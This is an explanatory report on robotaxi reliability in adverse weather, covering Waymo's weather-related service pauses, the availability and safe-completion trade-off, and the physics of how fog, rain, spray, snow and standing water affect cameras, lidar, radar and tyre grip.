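# Robotaxis in bad weather: demonstrated and operational reliability

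## How robotaxis work and what reliable service means

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody driving it. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. California approved its commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023. Riders there order a car through an app, and on a dry day the trip is usually uneventful. On Christmas Day 2025 (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*), they instead found a notice in the app that read "Service temporarily paused due to National Weather Service flash flood warning." Waymo had withdrawn its cars from the whole Bay Area that morning. The cars returned the same day, a company spokesperson confirmed to Guessing Headlights (*Another Week, Another Pause*), although a flash flood watch was due to last until 10 p.m. on Friday (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco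 service amid severe weather*). A watch means that flooding is possible, and a warning means that it is imminent or already happening. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service there again from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, ahead of a forecast storm.

The weather had become worse than Waymo was willing to let its cars drive in, though the cars themselves had not changed overnight. How the cars drive helps explain why a company would set that limit.

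### The driving loop

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human ready to take over. It runs as a loop that must repeat many times a second, because a car at 40 miles per hour covers nearly two metres in a tenth of a second.

The loop starts with sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, which the car needs to read a traffic light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing their echoes, so a pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has hit something 60 metres away. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. Companies disagree about which sensors a car needs. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Amazon's Zoox add radar and lidar.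 The choice matters in bad weather because rain and fog impair some of these sensors more than others.

Perception turns the raw readings into a description of the scene, such as where a cyclist is and how fast they are moving, where a van is parked, and how much of the road is open. It relies mostly on neural networks, which engineers train on very large numbers of examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Prediction, which is also mostly learned, then assigns each moving object several possible paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. If a cyclist is coming up behind a double-parked van, the most likely path probably swings out into the robotaxi's lane.

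Planning selects a path and a speed for the car. Methods vary, and companies publish limited detail about them. In a common arrangement, learned models propose or rank candidate paths, and hand-written checks reject any that would break a traffic law or pass too close to someone. Control converts the chosen path into steering angle, braking and motor torque, and corrects errors as the car moves. This stage mostly uses conventional engineering, with equations that a person can read and that include an assumption about how well the tyres grip.

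Most robotaxis also carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, which the operator prepares in advance. The software can match sensor readings against this map to locate the car far more precisely than satellite positioning allows. The map also gives the later stages advance information about the street's layout. However, it describes the street as it was when surveyed, so it can show where a road dips but not whether the dip is currently flooded.

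(Tesla trains much of this as one large network that runs from camera images to a driving path, so the boundaries between stages blur. The same jobs still need doing.)

Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so early errors carry into later stages. If the perception system classifies a lane under a foot of water as clear, even a faultless planner will produce a path straight through it. The learned stages are also exposed to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a network trained mostly on images of dry streets may receive a rain-streaked image at night. A hand-written controller can also fail in rain if its value for tyre grip is too high. An engineer can find and change that value, but cannot get a complete list of the conditions on which a trained network depends.

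### Driverless cars and driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The difference between levels 2 and 4 matters most here. At level 2, the car steers and manages its speed, but a human must always watch the road and remains the driver. At level 4, the system does all the driving within its stated conditions, including bringing the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong, and nobody on board needs to be able to drive. Robotaxis without a safety driver are level 4. Level 5 would have no limits on conditions, including weather, and no company runs a level 5 service.

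Tesla sells driver assistance to car owners and also runs a small driverless fleet, so the two are easy to confuse. US regulators are examining Tesla crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. The Texas Tribune reports that these crashes involved the partial self-driving software in customers' cars. Because a human was supposed to supervise the camera system in those cars, the crashes are only limited evidence about how a driverless fleet would perform.

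When fog hides the road from a level 2 car, the person behind the wheel is supposed to take over. A robotaxi passenger in the back seat cannot do that, and Tesla's Cybercab, which began running in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel. The makers of a level 4 system must therefore decide beforehand where and when it may drive. These stated conditions (roads, speeds, times, weather) are its *operational design domain*, or ODD, and formal standards govern how to write one. States can also restrict where the cars drive. In November 2026, California temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three of them entered an active construction zone, according to ABC News.

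An *ODD exit* is the moment when actual conditions stop meeting the ODD, whether or not the vehicle detects the change. Rain that gets heavier during a trip can cause one. *Degradation detection* is the function by which a vehicle detects that its own sensing has become too poor to rely on. It is only part of detecting an ODD exit, because the road ahead can be flooded while every sensor is clean and working.

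A car that cannot continue must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, ideally at the kerb. Often the software can first ask for *remote assistance*, in which a person in an operations centre looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path while the ADS stays in control of the car.

Both backups are weaker when a problem affects a whole city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power failure on 20 December 2025, five days before the Christmas pause, cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. KTVU reported that videos showed Waymo cars stopping abruptly at dark traffic lights, and that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to steer around them. A stopped car may be fairly safe for its passenger but still be a hazard to everyone else. An event like this also leaves many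 cars needing remote help at once, which strains a staff sized for an ordinary day. Operators therefore have a blunter tool, the *service pause*, which is a decision to stop offering rides in an area for a time.

### What counts as adverse weather

For a driving system, adverse weather is any condition that makes the road harder to see or grip. Rain does both, and spray, the dirty mist that other vehicles throw up from a wet road, can be worse than the rain itself. Fog and airborne dust reduce visibility but have little effect on grip, whereas ice can take away nearly all grip even on a clear night. Snow reduces both visibility and grip, and it also buries lane markings. Standing water hides the depth of the road beneath it. Low sun also counts because it shines straight into cameras.

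A rain forecast is therefore a poor predictor of the conditions that matter to an operator. Low sun is a problem on clear days, spray and standing water persist after rain stops, and flooding depends on drainage as much as on rainfall.

Human drivers also have trouble in these conditions. Waymo (2019) cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of the country's crashes each year. That figure indicates the scale of the problem, but it doesn't show how much bad weather raises the risk of a crash, because it doesn't account for how much people drive in such weather.

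### Demonstrated and operational reliability

*Demonstrated reliability* is how well a system performs in the conditions in which engineers tested it or its operator allowed it to drive. *Operational reliability* is the chance that the service accepts and safely completes a trip requested at any time, in any weather. Published safety figures nearly always measure demonstrated reliability. Waymo, for instance, says its rate of crashes with serious or worse injuries is 94% below that of human drivers over the same distance, a figure repeated in 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That figure covers only the miles Waymo drove and excludes those it declined to drive, such as on Christmas morning.

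Operational reliability splits into two factors:

$$R = A \times S$$

Here $A$ is *availability*, the share of requested trips (or of hours) that the service accepts, and $S$ is the probability that it completes an accepted trip safely.

Suppose 3% of ride requests in a hypothetical city arrive during storms, and the cars safely complete 99.9% of trips in ordinary weather but only 90% in a storm. If the operator pauses for every storm, $A$ is 0.97, $S$ is 0.999 and $R$ is about 0.969. If it never pauses, $A$ is 1, and $S$ and $R$ are both $0.97 \times 0.999 + 0.03 \times 0.90$, or about 0.996. Driving through storms therefore raises $R$, but it also roughly quadruples the share of accepted trips that fail, from 0.1% to 0.4%.

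The product $R$ gives the same weight to a refused trip and a failed trip, although a failed trip can be more dangerous. A rider whose request is refused may have to wait in the rain or call a human driver, while one whose trip fails may be sitting in a flooded underpass. $R$ is useful for describing what riders get, but an operator that simply maximised it would be making a mistake, so the two factors also need to be reported separately.

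Writing the same quantity out by type of weather exposes a further problem:

$$R = \sum_w p_w \, a_w \, s_w$$

In this version, $p_w$ is the share of requests that arrive in weather $w$, $a_w$ is the fraction of those requests that the service accepts, and $s_w$ is the chance of completing an accepted trip safely in that weather. An operator that pauses for every storm sets $a_{\text{storm}}$ to zero, so $s_{\text{storm}}$ drops out of the sum. The service's record would be the same whether $s_{\text{storm}}$ were 0.99 or 0.6, so a good record in fair weather can't show what would happen if the operator stopped pausing.

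Both factors are harder to measure than the formula suggests. One full day without service removes only about 0.3% of a year's hours, but people probably want more rides when it rains, so availability by requests is likely to be lower than availability by hours. Safe completion is also hard to define. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped short of floodwater in the San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026 and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Stopping kept the car out of the water, but it obstructed other traffic and was not a completed trip by any sensible definition.

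### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals. It served 15 US metropolitan areas with roughly 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. Herger writes a personal blog, but the numbers fit news reports from the month before. Much of the expansion is recent. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities at the start of September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and Las Vegas followed on 14 September. San Antonio was one of five cities where Waymo halted service in May over flooded roads, as TTNews reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service there opened to anyone with the app only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

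Tesla had just over 200 cars running without safety drivers in September, spread across six cities in Texas and Florida. Zoox was already carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas when Waymo arrived. Nevada's regulator has approved up to 8,000 cars in the county around Las Vegas over twelve months, including up to 5,000 for Tesla and 1,000 for Waymo, 商傳媒 reports. That is far more than any of these companies now runs there. Outside the United States, Chinese companies including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have carried passengers in cars with no driver.

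Most American robotaxi services are in warm places. Las Vegas and Phoenix are deserts, where the hazards are dust, low sun and occasional violent downpours. The Texas and Florida cities get heavy thunderstorms, and some of them flood easily. San Francisco has fog for much of the summer and Pacific storms in winter. Of Waymo's 15 areas, only Denver has long, snowy winters, and its service opened to the public in September, so the winter of 2026–27 is its first with public riders. Services in several other cities, including Dallas, which opened in February, have not yet operated through a full year of weather. Waymo also plans to expand to places with harder climates, and Herger's list of countries includes Canada, Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

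## What rain, fog, snow and standing water do to sensors and tyres

Snow in Denver this winter will shorten the distance at which Waymo's cars can detect an obstacle and lengthen the distance they need to stop. Rain and fog do the same in different proportions. A car can cope with any of these if it drives slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover. Standing water is the exception, because sensors can detect a flooded stretch in good time without showing how deep it is.

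Weather affects a sensor both in the air between the sensor and the object and on the window or cover that protects the sensor. Formulas from optics and radio engineering describe the effects in the air fairly well, but there are no comparable formulas for water on the cover, which often seems to matter more in rain.

### Cameras

A camera is a passive sensor, which collects whatever light objects happen to reflect. Software picks out an object by its contrast with the background. In fog, tiny droplets scatter some of the object's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it, so a distant car fades towards the grey of the fog. Koschmieder's law describes the result for each pixel:

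$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records, $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $d$ is the distance to the object in metres. The *extinction coefficient* $\beta$ is the rate per metre at which the fog removes light. The loss is exponential because every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a large set of simulated driving scenes, uses this law to add fog to clear images.

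Over a distance $d$, contrast shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ is the extinction coefficient. Visibility, $V$, is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5% of its clear-air value. Solving $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $V = \ln 20/\beta$, or about $3/\beta$. Fog with 50 m visibility has an extinction coefficient of about 3/50 = 0.06 per metre. In that fog, a car 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast, and a car 100 m away keeps 0.25%.

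Software can amplify weak contrast, but noise limits how much this helps. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, by chance alone, which is enough to hide a difference of 0.25%. Averaging over many pixels reduces the noise, but it helps less with a distant pedestrian, who covers fewer pixels than a lorry.

Rain holds its water in far fewer and larger drops than fog does, so it usually reduces visibility less, though drops on the glass are a separate problem. The best recent evidence comes from an outdoor test site that Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran from January 2022 to March 2024. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports that cameras, lidars and radars aimed at fixed targets up to 250 m away ran through 1,062 hours of rain, while five instruments spread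 across the site counted and sized the raindrops. The published analysis of rain covers only 20 October 2022, which had a violent burst peaking at 112 mm per hour and then several hours of light rain.

During the burst, the camera's image became less sharp as the rain got heavier. The later rain stayed below 7 mm per hour and had no visible effect for about half an hour. Drops then formed on the window of the camera's housing, and at times the image was less sharp than it had been in the much heavier rain. This comparison probably leaves out the worst of the downpour, because the heaviest rain fell before sunrise, when the camera could record little. The housing also stood still in a field, without the airflow over a moving car.

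Cameras on moving cars have further problems. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) provides labelled recordings from a car following another vehicle on wet roads. In some images a windscreen wiper blocks the view, and in others spray blurs the vehicle ahead or sunlight reflecting off the wet road washes it out completely. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 sequences in K-Radar, a widely used set of driving recordings, by image quality and finds 9 in which snow, rain or fog hides every object from the camera. K-Radar deliberately includes bad weather, so this share doesn't show how often a robotaxi would meet such conditions.

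### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. The price is that the light has to cross the weather twice. For a matt surface that faces the sensor and fills the laser beam, the range equation is

$$P_r = P_t \, \frac{\rho A_r \eta}{\pi R^2} \, e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where $P_r$ is the power that comes back and $P_t$ is the power of the outgoing pulse. The target reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light that hits it, $A_r$ is the area of the receiving lens, and $\eta$ is the fraction of light that survives the sensor's own optics. $R$ is the distance to the target, and $\alpha$ is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength, which in fog is close to the value for visible light. The 2 in the exponent accounts for the trip out and back. For a target narrower than the beam, power falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the square, which is one reason thin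 or distant objects drop out first.

In the same fog, with 50 m visibility, the exponential term for a target 50 m away is $e^{-2 \times 0.06 \times 50} = e^{-6}$, so the echo keeps about 0.25% of its clear-air strength. At 25 m it keeps 5%, and at 10 m it keeps 30%. Whether 0.25% is enough depends on how far the clear-air echo exceeds the sensor's detection threshold. A road sign may still register because its coating sends light straight back to the source, while a person in a dark coat at the same distance may not.

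Fog also produces its own echoes. Droplets send a little light directly back to the sensor, an effect called *backscatter*, and most of it comes from droplets within the first few metres. If the fog's echo is stronger than the target's, the lidar may report a false obstacle close to the car and miss the real object behind it. In Panwar and colleagues' lidar simulation, a strong enough fog echo replaces the target's point with a nearer one, and otherwise the target's point only gets dimmer.

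Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, drove a lidar-equipped car through very thick fog on a closed track. The laser light that fog scatters back weakens with distance at a rate set by the extinction coefficient, which Lee estimated from lidar points 0.5 to 3 m from the sensor. Two recordings gave 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, from which Lee calculates a usable range of about 17 to 19 m. The calculation divides 3.912 by the extinction coefficient. That figure corresponds to a 2% contrast limit, although the paper describes it as 5%, and a true 5% limit would give about 14 m. Both limits are also based on human eyesight, not lidar. Lee also compared predictions with the distance at which the lidar first registered a real object, which is a more informative check. Across six runs, the average error was 2 m, after Lee had fitted a small statistical model to the other runs.

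Better signal processing may recover some of what fog hides. An ordinary lidar reduces each returning pulse to one or a few points. A full-waveform lidar records how the returning light varies over time, so a weak peak from a car can still show up after the larger peak from the fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides recordings for training software to find these weak peaks, using a fog machine placed between the sensor and parked or moving vehicles. Its hardest category covers objects whose average echo is below 40% of its clear-air strength, because parts of an object tend to disappear below that level. Patchy fog weakens some rays much more than others, so an average of 40% can include rays that return nothing useful. Processing cannot recover an echo that is too weak to distinguish from the receiver's noise.

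Spray is more local than fog but can be just as disruptive. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), researchers sprayed water mist between a lidar and a car. The number of points on the car's front fell from 757 to between 282 and 325, a loss of around 60% at every water pressure and distance tested. Spray behind a moving vehicle also adds false points. *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations* shows a spray cloud whose points form an L, the shape that lidar typically records from the back and side of a car. A robotaxi may brake unnecessarily if its software mistakes the cloud for a car, but filtering out such shapes too aggressively may remove a real car. Snow can also cause false detections, and *WeatherMamba*'s review of earlier measurements lists them among the effects of controlled snowfall, together with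 dirty sensors and weaker signals.

Water on the lidar's cover degrades its readings further, because each drop acts as a small lens that bends the beam. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, found that drops clinging to the cover cause missing points and weaker echoes, and that the severity depends heavily on the cover's material. At the British site, the lidar's echo from its target weakened in heavy rain and in fog, but the number of points on the target rose. The point count alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how well that lidar was working. Smith and colleagues suggest that the count rose because water on the target's surface scattered more light back towards the sensor.

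### Radar

Fog is nearly transparent to car radar because of a difference in scale. A 77 GHz radar wave is about 4 mm long, while fog droplets are at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Raindrops are a millimetre or more, close enough to the wavelength to scatter and absorb the wave. The range equation for a target smaller than the beam is

$$P_r = \frac{P_t G^2 \lambda^2 \sigma}{(4\pi)^3 R^4} \; 10^{-\gamma R/5000}$$

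The symbols for power sent and received are the same as before. $G$ is the antenna's gain, or how strongly it concentrates power in one direction, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The target's *radar cross-section*, $\sigma$, measures how large an echo it gives, in square metres. The last term accounts for the weather, where $\gamma$ is the loss in decibels per kilometre and $R$ is in metres. A loss of 10 decibels (dB) leaves a tenth of the power, and a loss of 3 dB leaves about half.

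The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio standards, publishes a formula for how much rain weakens radio waves, $\gamma = k r^a$, where $\gamma$ is the loss in decibels per kilometre and $r$ is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives $k = 1.132$ and $a = 0.7177$ for horizontally polarised waves at 77 GHz. In heavy rain of 25 mm per hour, the loss is $1.132 \times 25^{0.7177}$, or about 11.4 dB per kilometre. A radar signal that reflects off an object 50 m away travels 100 m in total, so it loses 1.1 dB to the rain and keeps 77% of its power. The lidar echo in the fog example lost 26 dB over the same distance.

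The losses grow slowly with range. At 200 m in that rain, the radar echo keeps about 35% of its dry-air power. Because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance even in dry air, a radar that can just detect an object at 200 m in dry air can still detect it at about 160 m in that rain.

Rain in the air appears to weaken radar signals slightly more than lidar signals, and neither by much, although published comparisons seem to conflict. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calculates small losses for both, with radar's slightly larger. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives about 10 dB per kilometre for radar in rain of 25 mm per hour and about 35 for lidar, but the lidar figure is for air with less than half a kilometre of visibility, which is more typical of fog. A standard formula for lidar in rain gives about 9 dB per kilometre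 at that rate, equivalent to a visibility of well over a kilometre. Such a small loss suggests that lidar's troubles on wet roads come mostly from spray and wet surfaces.

At the British site, the radar's echo from a target 175 m away fell by 0.157 dB for each extra millimetre per hour of rain. At 25 mm per hour the loss is 3.9 dB, almost exactly what the ITU formula predicts. At the peak rate of 112 mm per hour, the formula predicts a loss of about 12 dB, but the echo dropped by 20 dB and almost vanished. Some hail fell at the same time and the surfaces were soaked, so the measurements can't separate the causes.

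On one foggy morning at the site, Smith and colleagues recorded radar echoes that kept weakening while visibility stayed steadily low. They attribute the decline to water building up on the targets and sensors, an effect that the usual account of fog leaves out. Panwar and colleagues, for example, left their simulated radar entirely unaffected by fog, reasoning that its wavelength is too long for droplets to matter. They are probably right about droplets in the air, but their simulation omits the wet surfaces that fog produces.

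Frozen water affects radar less than liquid water does. The 2021 survey estimates that snowfall heavy enough to cut visibility below 100 m weakens the signal by only about 6 dB per kilometre. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of liquid water on a radar can bend its beam, while a layer of ice has no measurable effect.

Radar's long wavelength lets it penetrate fog but also makes its picture coarse. The narrowest beam an antenna can form, in radians, is roughly the radar's wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 10 cm antenna that is 0.04 radians, or about 2 m across at a distance of 50 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked van can merge with the van. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart samples the same scene every 17 cm. Newer imaging radars have many more antenna elements, which give them finer resolution, though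 still coarser than lidar's. They are also called 4D radars because they measure distance, direction, height and speed.

Rain also reflects radar waves, and its echoes form a background called *clutter*. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railways, treats this as a ratio between the target's echo $S_t$ and the rain's echo $S_b$. In a common form,

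$$\frac{S_t}{S_b} = \frac{8\sigma}{\pi\,\theta^2 R^2\, c\tau\, \sigma_r}$$

where $\theta$ is the width of the beam in radians, $c$ is the speed of light, $\tau$ is the length of the pulse in time, and $\sigma_r$ is how strongly each cubic metre of rain reflects. Most car radars send long sweeps of frequency instead of short pulses, but their range resolution plays the same part. Everything in the denominator except $\sigma_r$ describes the volume of rain that the radar lumps together with the target. Transmitted power doesn't appear, because a stronger pulse brightens the rain as much as it brightens the target. Only a finer beam or better range resolution helps. A pedestrian has a small $\sigma$, and simulations that the 2021 survey reviews find that heavy rain can push a pedestrian's echo towards the background while a car still stands out.

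### Artificial and natural rain

Most measurements of sensors in bad weather come from chambers and sprinkler rigs, where researchers can repeat the same conditions. In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) tested a lidar and a 77 GHz radar in an indoor hall in Germany, with a pedestrian dummy at eight distances between 3 and 44 m. They used rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour, and fog with visibility of 20 m and 6 m. They counted the dummy as detected if the lidar placed at least ten points on it, or if the radar placed at least one. Fog impaired the lidar much more than the radar, in line with the formulas. Although the radar's software had already discarded detections that did not recur, the radar reported more points than expected out to 15 m in the heavier rain, which is consistent with clutter.

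Artificial rain covers only a short distance. The outdoor sprinklers used for *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) can produce 10 mm of rain per hour over 112 m, but 50 mm per hour over just 28 m. By the ITU formula, a radar signal travelling 28 m and back through the heavier rain would lose about 1 dB, which is easy to miss. Researchers can use such a rig to study wet sensor covers and nearby clutter, but can learn little from it about a storm that fills the whole street.

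Testing in natural rain avoids that problem, but the rain is hard to control and measure. Smith and colleagues could not arrange for heavy rain to fall in daylight, and even with five instruments on one field, their estimate of the rain rate was uncertain by up to 20 mm per hour during the burst. An operator monitoring a whole city has far fewer instruments per square kilometre. The sensors in the study also took time to recover after heavy rain stopped, presumably because surfaces had to dry. The current rain rate would not have revealed this delay or the drops left on a window.

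### Combining and cleaning sensors

Engineers combine sensors, an approach called *fusion*, in the hope that one will work where another fails. This depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. Darkness or mud on the camera lens doesn't affect the lidar. But fog scatters visible light and lidar's infrared light in much the same way, so a camera and a lidar tend to fail together in fog.

*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) compares sensor combinations in simulated streets where several vehicles share their sensor data. It scores them by average precision, a measure of detection that runs from 0 to 100. Lidar with cameras did best in clear weather and rain but dropped to 33 in fog. Radar with cameras reached 65 in sparse fog. It also beat lidar with radar in sparse fog, which suggests that a badly degraded sensor can make detection worse if the software keeps relying on it. Fusion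 software has to adjust continually how much it relies on each sensor, and how it does so is mostly learned.

Panwar and colleagues also found that adding radar improved detection at every density of fog. Their radar simulation left out fog, however, so some benefit was almost guaranteed. The improvement would probably be smaller on a real road with wet radar covers.

Radar can detect a stopped lorry in fog, but it can't detect colour, so it can't show whether a traffic light is red. A map gives the light's position but not its current state. In thick enough fog, a robotaxi may be able to avoid collisions but unable to cross a junction legally.

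Cleaning deals with water and dirt on the sensor cover. Waymo (2021) described water-repellent films, covers shaped to guide the airflow, pulses of air and small wipers. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) adds heating elements for winter. These methods address the blurring that the British camera suffered in light rain, so a car that uses them well should do better than that camera did behind a bare window in a field. But natural airflow weakens when the car stops at a junction, a wiper briefly blocks the sensor's view, and repeated wiping can wear the surface. None of these methods removes fog or spray from the air beyond the cover.

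Waymo (2026) says it has changed how its sixth-generation lidar lights the scene and processes echoes, so that it works better through heavy freeway spray, and that new algorithms improve its radar in rain and snow. Given the physics, these changes could plausibly help, but the company gives no ranges or error rates in spray, rain or snow. The new car also has fewer than half as many cameras as the old one, at higher resolution, so there are fewer camera windows to keep clean, but keeping each one clean matters more.

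### The case for cameras alone

Tesla has a reasonable argument for relying on cameras. People drive with their eyes, and engineers designed roads, signs and signals for eyesight. Extra sensors cost money, and when two of them disagree, the software has to decide which to use. The result for degraded lidar in simulated fog shows that such disagreement is a real concern. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "crutch".

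Lidar's clearest advantage over cameras is in the dark. In October 2026 Musk said that the main obstacle to running Tesla's Austin robotaxis later at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. A camera has almost no contrast to work with in that case, whereas a lidar emits its own light and can measure the kitten's shape if enough beams hit it. Most of this advantage disappears in fog, because the lidar's light has to travel through the fog to the object and back. Radar would be the most useful addition to a camera-only car in fog, but Tesla began phasing it out of its cars in mid-2021.

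Tesla has said that reading the camera's raw light counts directly, which it calls "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem of low sun. This could help when conventional image processing discards detail in very bright areas, but it can't restore light that fog has scattered or a smear of dirt has blocked before it reaches the lens.

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, covers nine crashes of Tesla's supervised system, including the pedestrian death mentioned earlier. In further crashes disclosed in Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to its degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes. These cases show that cameras lost important objects in glare and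 airborne obscurants such as dust or fog. They don't establish whether radar would have prevented the crashes, because none of the cars was using it.

A camera-only car could in principle drive safely in fog if it slowed to match what its cameras can detect. It would have to drive more slowly than a car with good radar, and in some fog it would have to stop. The safe speed depends on the road.

### Grip and stopping distance

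On a level road, a car braking as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance

$$D = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, the ratio of the tyres' maximum braking force to the car's weight. The car's mass cancels out. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, the distance is about 23 m with friction of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt. It is 41 m at 0.4, a reasonable value for a wet road, and 163 m at 0.1, which is typical of ice.

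A robotaxi that overestimates friction can brake too late to avoid a crash. Suppose its planner uses a friction coefficient of 0.7 on a wet road where the true value is 0.4, and the robotaxi starts braking 23 m before a stopped car. It will hit that car at about 26 mph, even if its sensors work perfectly.

Poor grip and poor visibility also compound each other. If the system needs half a second to detect an obstacle and start braking, the distance it must be able to sense is

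$$R = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

with $v$ in metres per second and $R$ in metres. Take a sensing range of 18 m, close to what Lee calculated for very thick fog. With friction of 0.4, the highest speed that satisfies the equation is about 23 mph. With friction of 0.1 it is about 12 mph. Even that assumes the obstacle isn't moving towards the car.

Friction is hard to measure in advance. A car can estimate it from how much its wheels slip when accelerating or braking, but gentle driving uses only a small part of the available grip and gives little information about the rest. The estimate also applies only to the road under the tyres, and a bridge 100 m ahead may have frozen first. Waymo says that its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Its cars also share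 weather data with others in the same city. This is sensible because cars can be warned where another has lost grip, although ice can form or melt before they arrive. Waymo has not said how often its software misclassifies the surface.

### Standing water

A tyre rolling on a wet road has to push water out through its tread grooves and to the sides. If the water can't escape fast enough, a wedge of it builds up under the tyre and carries part of the car's weight. This is called *hydroplaning*. If the water lifts the tyre completely off the road, the tyre can barely steer or brake.

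A tyre hydroplanes at roughly the speed where the pressure of the water it strikes equals its inflation pressure. At speed $v$, the water pressure is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho_w v^2$, where $\rho_w$ is the density of water, 1,000 kg per cubic metre. It reaches a typical tyre pressure of 250 kilopascals at 22 metres per second, or 50 mph. Good tread and a thin film of water raise the threshold because the water has somewhere to go, while worn tyres and deeper water lower it to near or below this estimate. Grip also starts to fall before the tyre lifts off the road. At 40 mph, the water pressure is more than 60% of the tyre pressure. Full hydroplaning is therefore mainly a danger on freeways and other fast roads, but a robotaxi can still lose much of its braking in a deep puddle on a city street.

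Deeper water causes trouble even at walking pace. A two-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres would float once the water rose 25 cm above the underside, or about 40 cm above the road if the car has 15 cm of clearance. Water leaking into the car delays this a little. The tyres lose their grip well before the car floats, because the water is holding up much of its weight, and a current can then push it sideways. Flooded roads led Waymo to halt service in San Antonio in May.

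Water depth is hard to measure from a moving car. *Estimation of Water Depth on Road Surfaces Using Accelerometric Signals* reports that commercial sensors can measure the film of water on a road but are too large and expensive for ordinary passenger fleets. The paper explores a cheaper method, which estimates depth from the vibration of the wheel arch as the tyre throws water against it. Earlier tests found a good correlation for films less than 0.25 mm deep, which could help with estimating grip in rain. A flood is around a thousand times deeper, and the method produces a reading only when the wheel is already in the water.

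Forward-facing sensors mostly detect the surface of standing water. A lidar 2 m above the road, aimed at calm water 20 m away, meets it at an angle of less than 6 degrees, and more than half of the light reflects away from the sensor. Often nothing comes back. If the reflected beam hits a wall and returns by the same route, the lidar records a point below the road. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of vehicle sensors, lists water among the surfaces that give missing or unusual lidar returns. Water also reflects radar waves, and absorbs those that enter it within about a millimetre. A camera can record reflections and ripples, but muddy water hides the bottom. A puddle 5 cm deep and a flooded dip 50 cm deep can therefore produce similar readings from any of these sensors.

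Indirect methods are more promising. If a detailed map records the height of the road and the car can locate the edge of the water, the depth at any point further in is the difference in road height between the edge and that point, as long as the water is still. On a road that slopes by 2%, misplacing the edge by a metre changes the estimate by only 2 cm. This method fails if the software doesn't recognise the water, if the current has washed the road away, or if the map's heights are wrong. The car can also judge the depth where other vehicles are from the height of the water against their wheels, but neither method helps much on an empty road at night.

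### Snow on the road

Snow reduces grip and changes how the road looks. A few centimetres are enough to hide lane markings from cameras and from lidar, which distinguishes paint from asphalt by how brightly each reflects. A robotaxi with a good map can manage without visible paint if it can match other features, such as buildings and poles, to the map.

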